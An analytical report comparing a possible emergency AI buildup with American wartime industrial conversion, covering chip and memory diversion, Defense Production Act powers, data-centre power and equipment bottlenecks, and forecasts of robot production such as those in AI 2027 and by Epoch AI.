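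For example, TSMC's first Arizona fab runs a 4-nanometre process, and Nvidia's Blackwell processors use a version of it. The fab also makes 100 million chips a year for Apple, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). To replace them with a processor it was already qualified to make there, TSMC would mainly have to change the masks.

If each Apple chip measures 100 square millimetres, about 600 fit on a wafer, and Apple's order takes about 170,000 wafers a year. A Blackwell processor uses two chips of about 800 square millimetres each, and about 60 chips of that size fit on a wafer. If 60 percent of them work, the same wafers would yield about six million good chips, enough for three million processors. Some of Apple's chips are probably smaller than 100 square millimetres, in which case its order takes fewer wafers and the number of processors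 would be lower. Based on the last three rows of the table above, the first of these processors could be in servers six to ten months after the switch.

Each processor also needs advanced packaging and eight stacks of HBM, or 24 million stacks in all. Phone chips use a different kind of packaging, so diverting their wafers to AI processors would not free any of the packaging capacity those processors need. As long as packaging remains the main bottleneck, extra wafers would yield few additional finished AI processors.

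Memory makers can switch DRAM capacity to HBM, but this leaves much less memory for other buyers. Micron has estimated that HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. A processor with 288 gigabytes of HBM therefore uses wafer capacity that could have produced about 864 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

This diversion is already well under way. In December 2026 the market research firm IDC estimated that about half of all DRAM and NAND (storage memory) goes to long-term supply agreements and committed AI orders (Faisal, 2026, *Your Next Phone Could Cost 30% More*). The table gives IDC's shipment forecasts, with the 2025 figures calculated from IDC's percentages.

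| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Change from 2025 to 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million | –25 percent |
| PCs | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million | –23 percent |

IDC has had to revise these forecasts. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) predicted a 16.7 percent fall in phone shipments for the year, and IDC now expects 14 percent. Shipments are still falling sharply. IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) reported a 22 percent drop in the third quarter, to 255.3 million phones. Memory is probably not the only cause, since Wei also mentioned economic uncertainty as a reason for weak consumer demand.

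TSMC does not seem to have shifted many advanced wafers from phones to AI chips. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that phones brought in about $9.8 billion, or 21 percent of TSMC's third-quarter revenue of $46.7 billion. A year earlier they brought in $9.9 billion, or about 30 percent of $33.1 billion. Higher prices may hide some fall in the number of phone wafers, but TSMC appears to have met AI demand mainly with new and upgraded capacity. So far the squeeze on consumers has come mostly from memory chips.

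### How much would a complete diversion add?

TSMC's revenue gives a rough ceiling on how much AI processor output could grow without new capacity. Advanced chips, those of the 7-nanometre generation or newer, bring in 79 percent of its wafer revenue. If AI systems already account for *a* percent of revenue, giving them all the remaining advanced capacity would increase AI output by (79 − *a*)/*a* times its current level.

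TSMC does not publish *a*. High-performance computing brings in 68 percent of its revenue, but that category also covers PC processors and ordinary servers. AI accelerators, narrowly defined, brought in less than 20 percent in 2025, but that figure excludes the general-purpose processors and network chips that an AI server also needs.

| AI systems' present share of TSMC revenue | Extra AI output from a complete diversion |
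|---|---|
| 25 percent | 216 percent |
| 40 percent | 98 percent |
| 50 percent | 58 percent |
| 68 percent | 16 percent |

A share of 40 to 50 percent seems most plausible, which would raise the supply of AI processors by roughly 60 to 100 percent. Revenue is only a crude measure of wafers, so the real figure could easily fall outside that range. AI already takes about half of memory capacity, so diverting the other half could at most double AI's supply. A complete diversion might therefore raise AI chip output by roughly 50 to 100 percent, once packaging had caught up.

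Ending production of new phones and PCs would allow a large increase in AI chip output, but only once. In January 2026 TSMC expected its AI revenue to grow by a mid-to-high-fifties percentage each year, which would double it about every 18 months. The switch would bring forward at most about a year and a half of the growth TSMC already expected. After that, AI output could grow only as fast as companies built new fabs.

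### The memory squeeze and the 1942 car ban

The War Production Board had to order carmakers to stop making cars, but memory chip makers have shifted production toward AI without a government forcing them to. They have less reason to keep serving their civilian market than the carmakers had in 1941, because AI customers pay more and sign long-term contracts. In July, Wei joked that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 percent gross margin.

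The market has also left a good deal of chip capacity serving phones and PCs. The 1942 order stopped passenger car production completely, while phone and PC makers will still ship about three quarters of their 2025 volume in 2027. A government could divert more capacity by ordering chipmakers to stop supplying phones, provided it had authority over the fabs, most of which are outside the United States.

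Prices also spread the burden differently from a ban, which stops production for rich and poor alike. When prices rise, people who can afford an expensive phone can still buy one. Gangwar (2026), in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, reports that IDC expects the average smartphone to cost $682 in 2027, about 50 percent more than in 2025, though part of the increase comes from the disappearance of cheap models. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that cheaper PCs are vanishing too, and that IDC expects no relief until late 2028 and no rebound in PC sales even if demand from AI cools.

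The shortage also gives suppliers a reason to distrust their customers' forecasts, as the economists at the War Production Board distrusted the armed services' requests. Wei told analysts that TSMC's customers all try to be truthful about how many chips they need, but that their combined figures are too high. TSMC checks on the progress of AI data centres to make sure its chips don't end up in storage. It has more reason to be careful than the wartime services had, because it pays for its own fabs.

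### What American fabs can make now

American companies design most of the world's AI chips, but American fabs make only a small share of them. TSMC made its first Blackwell wafers in Arizona in October 2025, and they still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. That month Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a large plant in Arizona and expected to start production there in early 2028.

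TSMC has the biggest plans for American production. In July 2026 it raised its planned investment in Arizona by $100 billion to $265 billion. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) says the plan includes between six and more than ten fabs for advanced processors, along with packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has not published a production date, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). Only the first fab was in volume production by then. TSMC is also studying sites in Texas.

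Intel is the only American company that makes leading-edge processors in its own fabs. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA machines to make some of its most advanced products. TSMC does not plan to adopt them until 2030. Intel also offers the advanced packaging method that Wei welcomed. But it has made few AI accelerators for other companies, and Wei stresses that customers need years to adapt their designs to a new manufacturer's process.

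Samsung announced a fab at Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and first aimed to start production in 2024. It found few customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025, and then aimed to start in 2026. Micron makes most of its DRAM in Asia but is building fabs in Idaho and New York. In December 2025 it expected the first wafers from Idaho in mid-2027 and no supply from New York until about 2030.

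Tesla and SpaceX have also begun a chip-making project called Terafab. In October 2026 TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, and Wei insisted that TSMC run any fab they shared. Like Ford when it began building bombers, Tesla and SpaceX have plenty of money and experience of mass production but still need help from firms that know the product. However, TSMC is Taiwanese, whereas the firms that helped Ford were American and the US government could direct them.

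### Losing access to Taiwan

Taiwan will remain TSMC's main base even after the company expands in America. TSMC is building 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants on the island over the next several years. According to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, TSMC's managers said in January 2026 that a significant share of its future 2-nanometre capacity would be in the United States but most production would stay in Taiwan.

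A blockade or war would therefore stop most of the world's production of advanced AI processors and cut off most advanced packaging, a large part of Micron's DRAM, and many server components. The Arizona fab could continue for a time, but without TSMC's engineers and suppliers in Taiwan, it would struggle to expand or even solve production problems.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmaking would take at least three years and $350 billion. The cost would probably be much higher today, because the estimate predates the AI boom and TSMC alone now plans to spend about three quarters as much in Arizona. Three years is also optimistic by Wei's rule of three to five years for a single fab in normal conditions.

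If Taiwan's EUV machines were lost, fabs and experienced staff might be harder to replace than the machines. Suppose 150 of the world's 300 machines were in Taiwan. ASML plans to make about 85 in 2027 and perhaps 110 in 2028, so it could replace the lost machines by the second half of 2028 if it sent all the new ones to other countries. But few fabs outside Taiwan would be ready to house them by then, and TSMC's most experienced staff would be on the island. The United States was in a similar position in 1942, when Japan cut off its natural rubber and the country had to build up a synthetic rubber industry.

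The chips already in American data centres would keep working for several years, but American companies would find it very hard to add more. An emergency order could reserve the output of every surviving fab for AI, including the Arizona chips that Apple now buys, but companies would still have to find the HBM and packaging needed to make working processors.

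## What could emergency money and powers speed up today?

A government could try to speed up an AI buildup by issuing emergency orders to reserve chips, spending more money, or lifting rules that slow construction. The Roosevelt administration used money and orders together, but it still had to wait years for its new bomber plants.

### War spending and AI spending

The national accounts give these approximate shares for American defence spending. Other estimates differ by a few percentage points, depending on what they include in war spending.

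| Year | Defence spending as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 1940 | 2 percent |
| 1941 | 11 percent |
| 1942 | 31 percent |
| 1943 | 41 percent |
| 1944 | 42 percent |
| 1945 | 36 percent |

AI spending is now about where defence spending was in 1940. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up what four big technology companies expect to invest in buildings and equipment this year.

| Company | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
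|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

If American GDP is about $32 trillion this year, the total is 2.3 percent of it. Some of the money goes to warehouses or to sites abroad, but the figure leaves out Oracle, SpaceX and many smaller builders. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a broader estimate by the data firm FactSet of close to $800 billion, or 2.5 percent of GDP.

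To match the defence share of 1941, AI companies would have to spend about $3.5 trillion a year, nearly five times what they spend now. Matching the 1942 share would take about $10 trillion a year.

Companies already can't always spend their money on time. The four companies invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Yet their combined investment forecast for 2026 has fallen slightly since July, because Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft did so because other firms delivered data-centre capacity late. Federal money would not have helped Microsoft much with that delay. Where suppliers are already at full capacity, extra money mostly raises prices at first, as it has for memory chips.

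### Who pays for a useless plant?

In 1940 many companies feared that they would build an arms plant and then lose their orders. For example, a company that spent $40 million on an engine plant and made $10 million a year from war orders after running costs would need four years of orders to recover its money (the figures are invented). If peace came after two years and nobody wanted the factory, the company would lose $20 million.

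The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC), founded in August 1940, took over that risk. It paid the $40 million and owned the plant, while the company paid rent, often a nominal amount. When the orders stopped, the company could hand the plant back, and many leases also gave it an option to buy. The DPC put roughly $7 billion into plants and equipment during the war. That was more than 3 percent of 1943 GDP, and the same share of GDP today would be about $1.1 trillion.

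Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts protected companies from a different risk, that of the weapon itself costing more to make than expected. Suppose a company expects a batch of engines to cost $100 million and agrees to a fee of $5 million. If the engines cost $130 million, the government pays $135 million and the company still earns its fee. With a fixed price of $110 million, the company would have lost $20 million. Because the fee did not grow with costs, the company gained nothing by running them up. The First War Powers Act of December 1941 banned contracts that set the fee as a percentage of costs, which would have rewarded waste.

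Today's AI investors also risk being left with useless plants. Before a developer builds a data centre, a technology company often promises to rent it for many years. Technology companies also promise to buy power plants' electricity. Developers can borrow against these promises. In effect, the technology company takes on the developer's risk, as the DPC took on Chrysler's, but nobody has promised to cover the technology company's own losses.

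Five companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future leases, construction, energy and equipment by the end of October, according to 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), an AI-generated article on a Chinese financial site. Alphabet, Google's parent company, accounted for over $1 trillion of this, almost eight times as much as a year earlier, and it has to pay even if the demand does not appear.

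Chittum (2026) reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that two days of results in late October showed strong demand for AI at Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. AI chips also have civilian customers, which tanks did not. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, while a building or a power line lasts for decades.

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for the industry's borrowing. She soon withdrew the remark, and the company said it did not want government guarantees. A DPC for data centres would probably pay for a lot of construction that companies already plan to do. Federal money could make more difference to their suppliers, some of which are much more cautious about expanding.

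### From the War Powers Acts to the Defense Production Act

The First War Powers Act changed the rules on contracts and let Roosevelt reorganise federal agencies without asking Congress each time. A law of May 1941 gave him the power to allocate materials, and Congress strengthened that law in the Second War Powers Act of March 1942. These laws supported the War Production Board's orders to industry.

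The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 revived many of these powers for the Korean War. It originally had seven parts, but Congress renewed only three in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

| Power | Second World War | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Put government orders first | Yes | Yes, under Title I of the DPA |
| Divide scarce materials among users | Yes | Yes, under Title I, if the president makes certain findings |
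| Pay for new industrial capacity | Yes, mainly through the DPC | Yes, under Title III, within limits |
| Set prices and wages | Yes | Lapsed from the DPA in 1953 |
| Requisition property | Yes | Lapsed from the DPA in 1953, though other laws give narrower powers |

Under Title I, a company must accept a priority order, fill it before ordinary ones, and pass the priority on to its suppliers. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. Priority orders are rated DO or DX, and DX orders go first. The priority ratings that broke down in 1942 worked in much the same way.

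Title I also allows allocation, for which the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists two conditions. The president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without significantly disrupting civilian supplies. In the Defense Production Act itself, these conditions apply to orders that control a material's general distribution. Presidents have rarely used allocation since the Cold War, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to keep scarce masks and gloves from leaving the country.

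Title III of the Defense Production Act (DPA) lets the president offer loans, guarantees, subsidies and purchase commitments. A subsidy or purchase commitment of more than $50 million normally requires an act of Congress, although the president can waive this in a declared emergency. An advanced chip factory costs $20 billion or more. The DPA also limits the uncommitted money in its fund to $750 million at the end of a year.

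Congress has given the programme at least $13.1 billion since the 2020 budget year, including $10 billion for the pandemic. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion for 2027, and the largest items are chemicals, critical materials and munitions. That would be a large increase, but it equals about two weeks of investment by the four technology companies and less than 3 percent of what the DPC's share of GDP would amount to today.

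### An act with six days left

On 5 December 2026 the Defense Production Act (DPA) was in force, but most of it was due to expire on 11 December. It had already lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress revived it until January 2026 and then extended it until 30 September, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap budget law moved the date again, using the wording in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026).

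On 3 December Congress had still not passed another stopgap or this year's defence policy bill, either of which could extend the act. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that the Senate's Republican leader was preparing to combine the two. If the act lapsed, the government could still place priority orders for the armed forces under the Selective Service Act, which has no expiry date and allows the government to take over a plant that refuses them.

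An ordinary budget dispute can hold back a buildup. While the stopgap law is in force, it bars the Pentagon from starting new production programmes or raising production rates above the 2026 level, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

A House committee voted 41 to 0 in April for a bill that would renew the DPA until 2031. The bill would raise the limit on the fund to $2 billion and let officials spend more than $50 million on a project without a separate act of Congress. But it would restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A president who wanted to use priority orders for AI would first have to declare an emergency, which presidents have seldom found difficult.

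### How presidents have used it lately

Recent uses of the Defense Production Act have concerned energy and weapons more than chips. In June 2026 President Trump invoked it to deal with constraints on munitions production, CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

Electricity is the closest link to AI. Title III requires a formal finding, called a presidential determination, and one of Trump's lists transformers, transmission lines and conductors as essential to national defence. In October the Energy Department used it to offer up to $50 million for a grid project in Virginia and West Virginia. Boudreau (2026) notes in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that an older source of federal grid money was running out.

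The money comes from a $1 billion fund that Congress created in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the department has also set aside up to $425 million for 13 coal power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Several of the projects it announced in October were in places with close election races. Roosevelt's war agencies had political troubles too, but spreading the money this way will do little to shorten the wait for any one piece of equipment.

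The grid project should add about 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in two years. At the same federal cost per megawatt, enough capacity for a one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre would cost about $172 million. The data centre itself, including its chips, would cost something like $50 billion. Even if the full cost of the grid work were several times the federal share, it would be a small part of the total. A technology company would gladly pay that much to have the work done sooner, so something other than a lack of money must account for most of the two years.

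In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA to make the AI company Anthropic supply its models without the restrictions it wanted on their military use, but the government has not issued an order. The dispute was about the terms of access to software, not production capacity. For chips, the administration has preferred tools other than the DPA. In August 2025, for example, it took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel, mostly in exchange for subsidies that Congress had already approved.

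Emergency powers can also slow construction. On 26 August 2026, Trump used a different emergency law to restrict foreign-made grid equipment (The White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). Walton (2026) reports in *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* that manufacturers wanted clearer rules, especially for software whose origin is hard to establish. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Trump Foreign Equipment Order Perplexes Power Cos* expected the order to make projects slower and more expensive.

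The consultancy Rystad Energy expects the order to disrupt supplies of battery storage more than supplies of the transformers and switchgear it was aimed at, according to Baystreet.ca's *Trump's Grid Security Order Could Backfire on America's AI Boom*. That is plausible, since China dominates battery production but supplies few of America's large transformers. In November, companies were still complaining that the order restricted equipment based on where it came from rather than what it could do, Trabish (2026) reports in *Trump ban on foreign grid components sparks industry concern over cost, practicality*.

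### Orders stop at the border

An American priority order works because a court can punish a company that ignores it. TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, SK Hynix's memory plants in South Korea and ASML's factory in the Netherlands are under other governments, so Washington could only ask them to put its orders first.

The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with friendly countries, including the Netherlands and South Korea. Each side agrees to ask its companies to favour the other's defence orders. These arrangements are not binding, and Taiwan was not on the Pentagon's list in 2025. Export controls give Washington more leverage over ASML, because its machines contain American parts. Washington can use them to stop ASML from selling a machine to China, but not to make it build another one for Arizona.

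The American government has authority over the companies that buy most of the AI chips. It could require Nvidia to fill federal orders first from the processors TSMC delivers, and require TSMC to do the same with the output of its Arizona fab. A president could therefore decide who gets a large share of the world's new AI chips, but could not increase the number made.

### Chips that are already running

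A government can redirect existing AI chips much faster than Roosevelt could convert factories. A car plant needed new tools before it could make tank parts, but a data centre can switch from running chatbots to training a new model by loading different software.

Figures from Meta suggest how fast a large cluster can restart. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on about 16,000 Nvidia chips. Training stopped 466 times, mostly because equipment failed, but Meta still used more than 90 percent of the time productively. It therefore lost at most about 130 hours, an average of less than 17 minutes per stop.

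That was the same job restarting on the same machines. A new user would also have to copy in its data and adapt its programs. This could take days, or months if the programs were written for Nvidia chips and the new machines use Google's. Some clusters lack the fast connections that training a large model requires.

Title I covers services as well as goods, so a president could probably place a priority order for computing time. If a project used 5 percent of America's AI chips and the government raised that to 50 percent, the project would have ten times the computing power within weeks. If it instead bought its own chips and doubled its stock every 18 months, the same increase would take five years.

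The country would have no more computing power than before. Other companies would have to give up customers and research, and they would fight the order in court. Companies with several businesses have already made such choices on their own. CNBC reported in June 2024 that Elon Musk had told Nvidia to send his social media company, X, 12,000 processors meant for Tesla, his car company. Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn them on.

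### An appliance factory in Memphis

Buildings and electricity are the next limits. The fastest known conversion of a factory for AI took place in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024, when xAI, another Musk company, took over a closed Electrolux appliance factory of about 785,000 square feet. xAI says it had 100,000 Nvidia chips running there after 122 days and doubled the number in another 92.

The factory saved xAI the time needed to build foundations, walls and a roof, but it had nowhere near enough electricity. The company announced the project in June 2024, and the local grid did not deliver 150 megawatts until May 2025. In the meantime, xAI used batteries and gas turbines on trailers. Residents and environmental groups objected that the turbines had no air permits, and the county approved 15 of them only in July 2025.

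The 122 days therefore show how fast a company can fill a building when it already has chips on order, has plenty of money and is reluctant to wait for permits. A government could recreate most of those conditions. In *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (The White House, 2025), Trump already ordered federal agencies to speed up their part of the process. State and local approvals would be harder to speed up, and so would the supply of trailer-mounted turbines, which other data-centre builders now want too.

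### Car and battery plants

The former General Motors plant at Lordstown, Ohio, is a closer parallel to wartime Detroit. GM stopped making cars there in 2019. Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, bought the plant in 2022 to make electric vehicles but found few customers. In August 2025 Foxconn sold it to the Japanese investor SoftBank and stayed on as a partner to make equipment for AI data centres.

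Press reports that autumn gave early 2026 as the target for starting production, about half a year after the sale. Nvidia said in April 2025 that new server plants in Houston and Fort Worth would need 12 to 15 months to reach mass production. If production started on schedule, using an existing building could save half a year or more. An old car plant suits server assembly because the work mostly takes floor space, electricity for testing and people to fit purchased parts into racks.

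Battery plants can keep more of their equipment when they convert. When demand for electric cars was weaker than expected, several companies switched to making batteries that store electricity for the grid and data centres. The Korean firm LG Energy Solution halted construction of a storage-battery factory in Arizona in mid-2024 and moved the work to its car-battery plant in Holland, Michigan, where it began mass production about a year later.

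In December 2025 Ford said it would convert a nearly new battery plant at Glendale, Kentucky, to make storage batteries. It planned to invest about $2 billion, have the first capacity ready within 18 months, and reach 20 gigawatt-hours a year by late 2027. Fully charged, a year's output could run five one-gigawatt data centres for four hours. Such batteries can supply a data centre during the few hours when the grid is short of power, but they don't generate any electricity.

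Ford's conversion will take longer than LG's partly because Ford has to install lines for a different battery chemistry. It will take 18 months to reach first capacity, at least as long as the average new aircraft assembly plant of the 1940s took to produce its first plane.

### A new gigawatt

A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that the first five American sites of that size would reach a gigawatt between one and about three and a half years after construction started.

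The site the developer Crusoe is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, falls in the middle. Construction began in June 2024, and the first racks of Nvidia chips arrived 12 months later. The builders expected to finish all eight buildings, with 1.2 gigawatts, in mid-2026, about 24 months after construction began.

These times are fast for such large projects, but they start at groundbreaking, so they exclude the time spent finding land and, above all, electricity. Power plant developers wait much longer. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical plant completed in 2023 took nearly five years from its grid connection request to commercial operation.

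An emergency order could shorten part of that wait. In 2025 a Duke University team led by Tyler Norris estimated that the existing American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users cut back briefly when the system was under strain, giving up about 0.25 percent of their maximum annual use. Regulators could offer faster connections on those terms without building anything. The Energy Department can also use emergency orders to keep old plants open, as it has done since May 2025 with a large coal plant in Michigan. Both measures draw on existing capacity, like the idle factories of 1940, and that capacity would run out.

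### Turbines and transformers

After that, new data centres need new power equipment, and its manufacturers are in much the same position as the machine tool builders of 1940. Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, make most of the world's large gas turbines. The blades in the hottest part of a turbine are single crystals of metal, and only a few foundries can cast them.

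In December 2025 GE Vernova had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts of turbines, or four years' work at the 20 gigawatts a year it aimed to reach in 2026. It planned to raise annual output to 24 gigawatts by mid-2028, an increase of about 10 percent a year. AI chip supply is growing several times as fast. The company is cautious because American utilities ordered far too many turbines around 2000, and the end of that boom left manufacturers with factories they did not need.

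A priority order could move a federal project to the front of the queue. If a factory makes 100 turbines a year and the government claims ten of the next batch, it gets them within months, but ten other customers wait longer because the factory still makes only 100. To raise output to 130, the government would have to do what the DPC did for machine tools and promise years ahead to buy any turbines that private customers did not want. Title III allows such promises. They would probably do more good for turbines than for data centres, because fear of a bust is holding back investment in turbine production, but the new casting and assembly lines would still take years to build.

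Some companies have found ways around the queue. ProEnergy, a Missouri firm, rebuilds used Boeing 747 engines as 48-megawatt generators. By October 2025 it had sold 21 of them to two data-centre projects, totalling a little over a gigawatt. This is conversion in the full wartime sense, but it depends on a limited supply of old jet engines.

Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and its users, are also hard to get. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found in 2025 that buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for one. It estimated that American supply would fall 30 percent short of demand that year and that imports made up about 80 percent of supply. Manufacturers design many of these transformers for a particular site, and skilled workers wind much of the copper by hand. The United States also has only one producer of the special steel for their cores.

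President Biden declared transformers essential to national defence under the DPA in June 2022, four years before Trump's determination, but the declaration did not build any factories. Hitachi Energy, one of the largest manufacturers, announced a $457 million transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 and expected to open it in 2028, with full production presumably later.

### What could arrive within a year?

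What emergency money and powers could speed up depends on whether a government wants to supply one urgent project or raise national output. Priority orders are far better at supplying one project.

| Input | More for one favoured project within a year? | More for the whole country within a year? |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time on existing chips | Yes, within days or weeks | No |
| New AI chips | Yes, from deliveries to American companies | Some, if foreign chipmakers divert capacity from phones and PCs |
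| Factory buildings turned into data centres | Yes, in about four months if power is available | Yes |
| Server assembly | Yes | Yes, but chips limit the number of servers |
| Small generators and batteries | Yes | Some |
| Spare capacity on the existing grid | Yes | Yes, with flexible connections, until it runs out |
| New gigawatt-scale data centres | The first buildings, if work starts at once | Mostly those already under construction |
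| Large turbines and transformers | Yes, by taking other buyers' places | Very few |
| New transmission lines | Rarely | No |
| New chip fabs and EUV machines | No new fab; perhaps a few machines, if ASML agrees | No |

Money helps most with buildings, servers and small generators, in the middle of the table, because many companies can make or install them and higher prices draw in more workers. Emergency orders are most useful for the chips at the top, which already exist but are being used by someone else. For turbines, transformers and fabs, money committed in December 2026 would not begin to raise output until about 2028 or later.

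## What does the wartime record imply for forecasts of robots and of breakout?

Car plants can't make chips, but they might make robots, and forecasters have applied the wartime record to robots more directly than to any other AI product. Their estimates differ by years, mainly because only some assume that AI, rather than people, would run the factories.

### From car plants to robot plants

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, an AI far more capable than any person starts directing American industry in 2028, and a Chinese rival does the same in China. Both governments create special economic zones where many of the usual rules do not apply. The American AI instructs human workers through phones and augmented-reality glasses, and by the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month. In a box, *AI 2027* describes the wartime conversion of car factories and forecasts "something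 similar, except faster because superintelligences are directing and managing the whole process".

Estimates of how much faster AI could make industrial conversion are guesses. *AI 2027* estimates in a footnote to its PDF version that conversion would go about five times as fast as in the war if a million superintelligent AIs were in charge, but calls this very uncertain. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, suggested a threefold speedup on the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025. The fastest wartime conversion the team had found took about three years, from the decision to make bombers to a rate of one an hour. Alexander called it "a comedy of errors" and thought AI might do the same in about a year.

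Ford built Willow Run, the plant that aimed to produce a bomber an hour, from the ground up rather than converting a car factory. It took 41 or 42 months from the contract to reach its best month. A third of that time is 14 months, and a fifth is eight. The mistake of treating Willow Run as a conversion does not help the sceptics much, because real conversions were faster. Companies took about 23 months to switch a car-engine factory to aircraft engines, and today an American car plant can retool for a new vehicle in six to ten months. One year for a single robot plant is therefore not absurd, even with human managers.

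The total is harder to believe. In the scenario's other ending, American factories make about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of them might yield 100,000 robots a month. This assumes one robot for each car the plants used to make. Within about five months, output is heading for a million a month, including self-driving vehicles and assembly-line equipment as well as humanoids. The dates are also early by the team's own estimates. According to a note added in November 2025, 2027 was the single most likely year for such AI when the scenario came out, but the writers' median estimates were later.

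Carl Shulman, whose research underlies several of the later estimates, made a bolder calculation on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. The world builds more than 60 million cars a year. At about 1.5 tonnes each, that is 90 million tonnes of machinery, enough for a billion 90-kilogram robots. Shulman noted that the wartime conversion took several years without "superhuman intelligence and management at every step". He argued that AI could supply both by coaching untrained workers through a headset, since even in a modern factory people spend much of their time looking and deciding rather than moving their hands.

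Weight is a poor guide to how many robots a car plant could make. A commenter on *How quickly could robots scale up* objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints per kilogram than a car. The post's author agreed that this might halve the estimate, and mentioned a suggestion that batteries for a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's present lithium output. Another commenter thought that a wartime effort without advanced AI could raise production from 10,000 robots a year to a billion in five years. Production would have to grow tenfold every year, a rate that American tank output reached only in 1941, when it started from almost nothing.

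### Robots with human managers

Epoch AI estimated how fast robot production could grow if ordinary engineers and managers ran it. It assumed that robots suddenly become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand almost unlimited, and used two methods to estimate how many robots the world could be making by the end of 2030.

One forecast uses the wartime multipliers. The world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and Epoch AI expects a rate of about 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. If a demand shock multiplies that annual growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2, as in the closest historical cases, it rises to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years of such growth from the end-2027 rate gives 9 to 34 million a year, close to the study's rounded range of 10 to 30 million.

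This method is less cautious than it looks because it applies the wartime acceleration to a product already growing very fast from a tiny base. Even its low estimate has humanoid production growing faster than American fighter production did after 1940.

The other approach, which starts from factories and parts, gives lower numbers. Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. The American aircraft industry probably had about as much floor space at its wartime peak. Staffing looks easier, as Epoch AI estimates that the plants would need 40,000 workers to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run.

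The scarcest part is the reducer, a precision gearbox that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Epoch AI's model humanoid needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. Manufacturers make about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year, so the supply of either type would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. That is one two-thousandth of Shulman's billion. A car plant could assemble robots, but other firms would first have to build many more gear factories, just as tank plants in 1942 had to wait for tracks.

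Reducers are much easier to make than chips. They need precision of a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Chinese firms are already expanding. Epoch AI thinks output could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. But companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Epoch AI therefore considers 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would take unusual luck, and probably robots with simple hands.

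*AI 2027* also has its decisive AI arriving at the end of 2027, so both forecasts start from the same date. Its million robots a month equals 12 million a year, which is above the top of Epoch AI's plausible range and comes two years sooner. Part of the gap arises because the scenario counts other robots besides humanoids. The rest depends on how much time AI managers could save.

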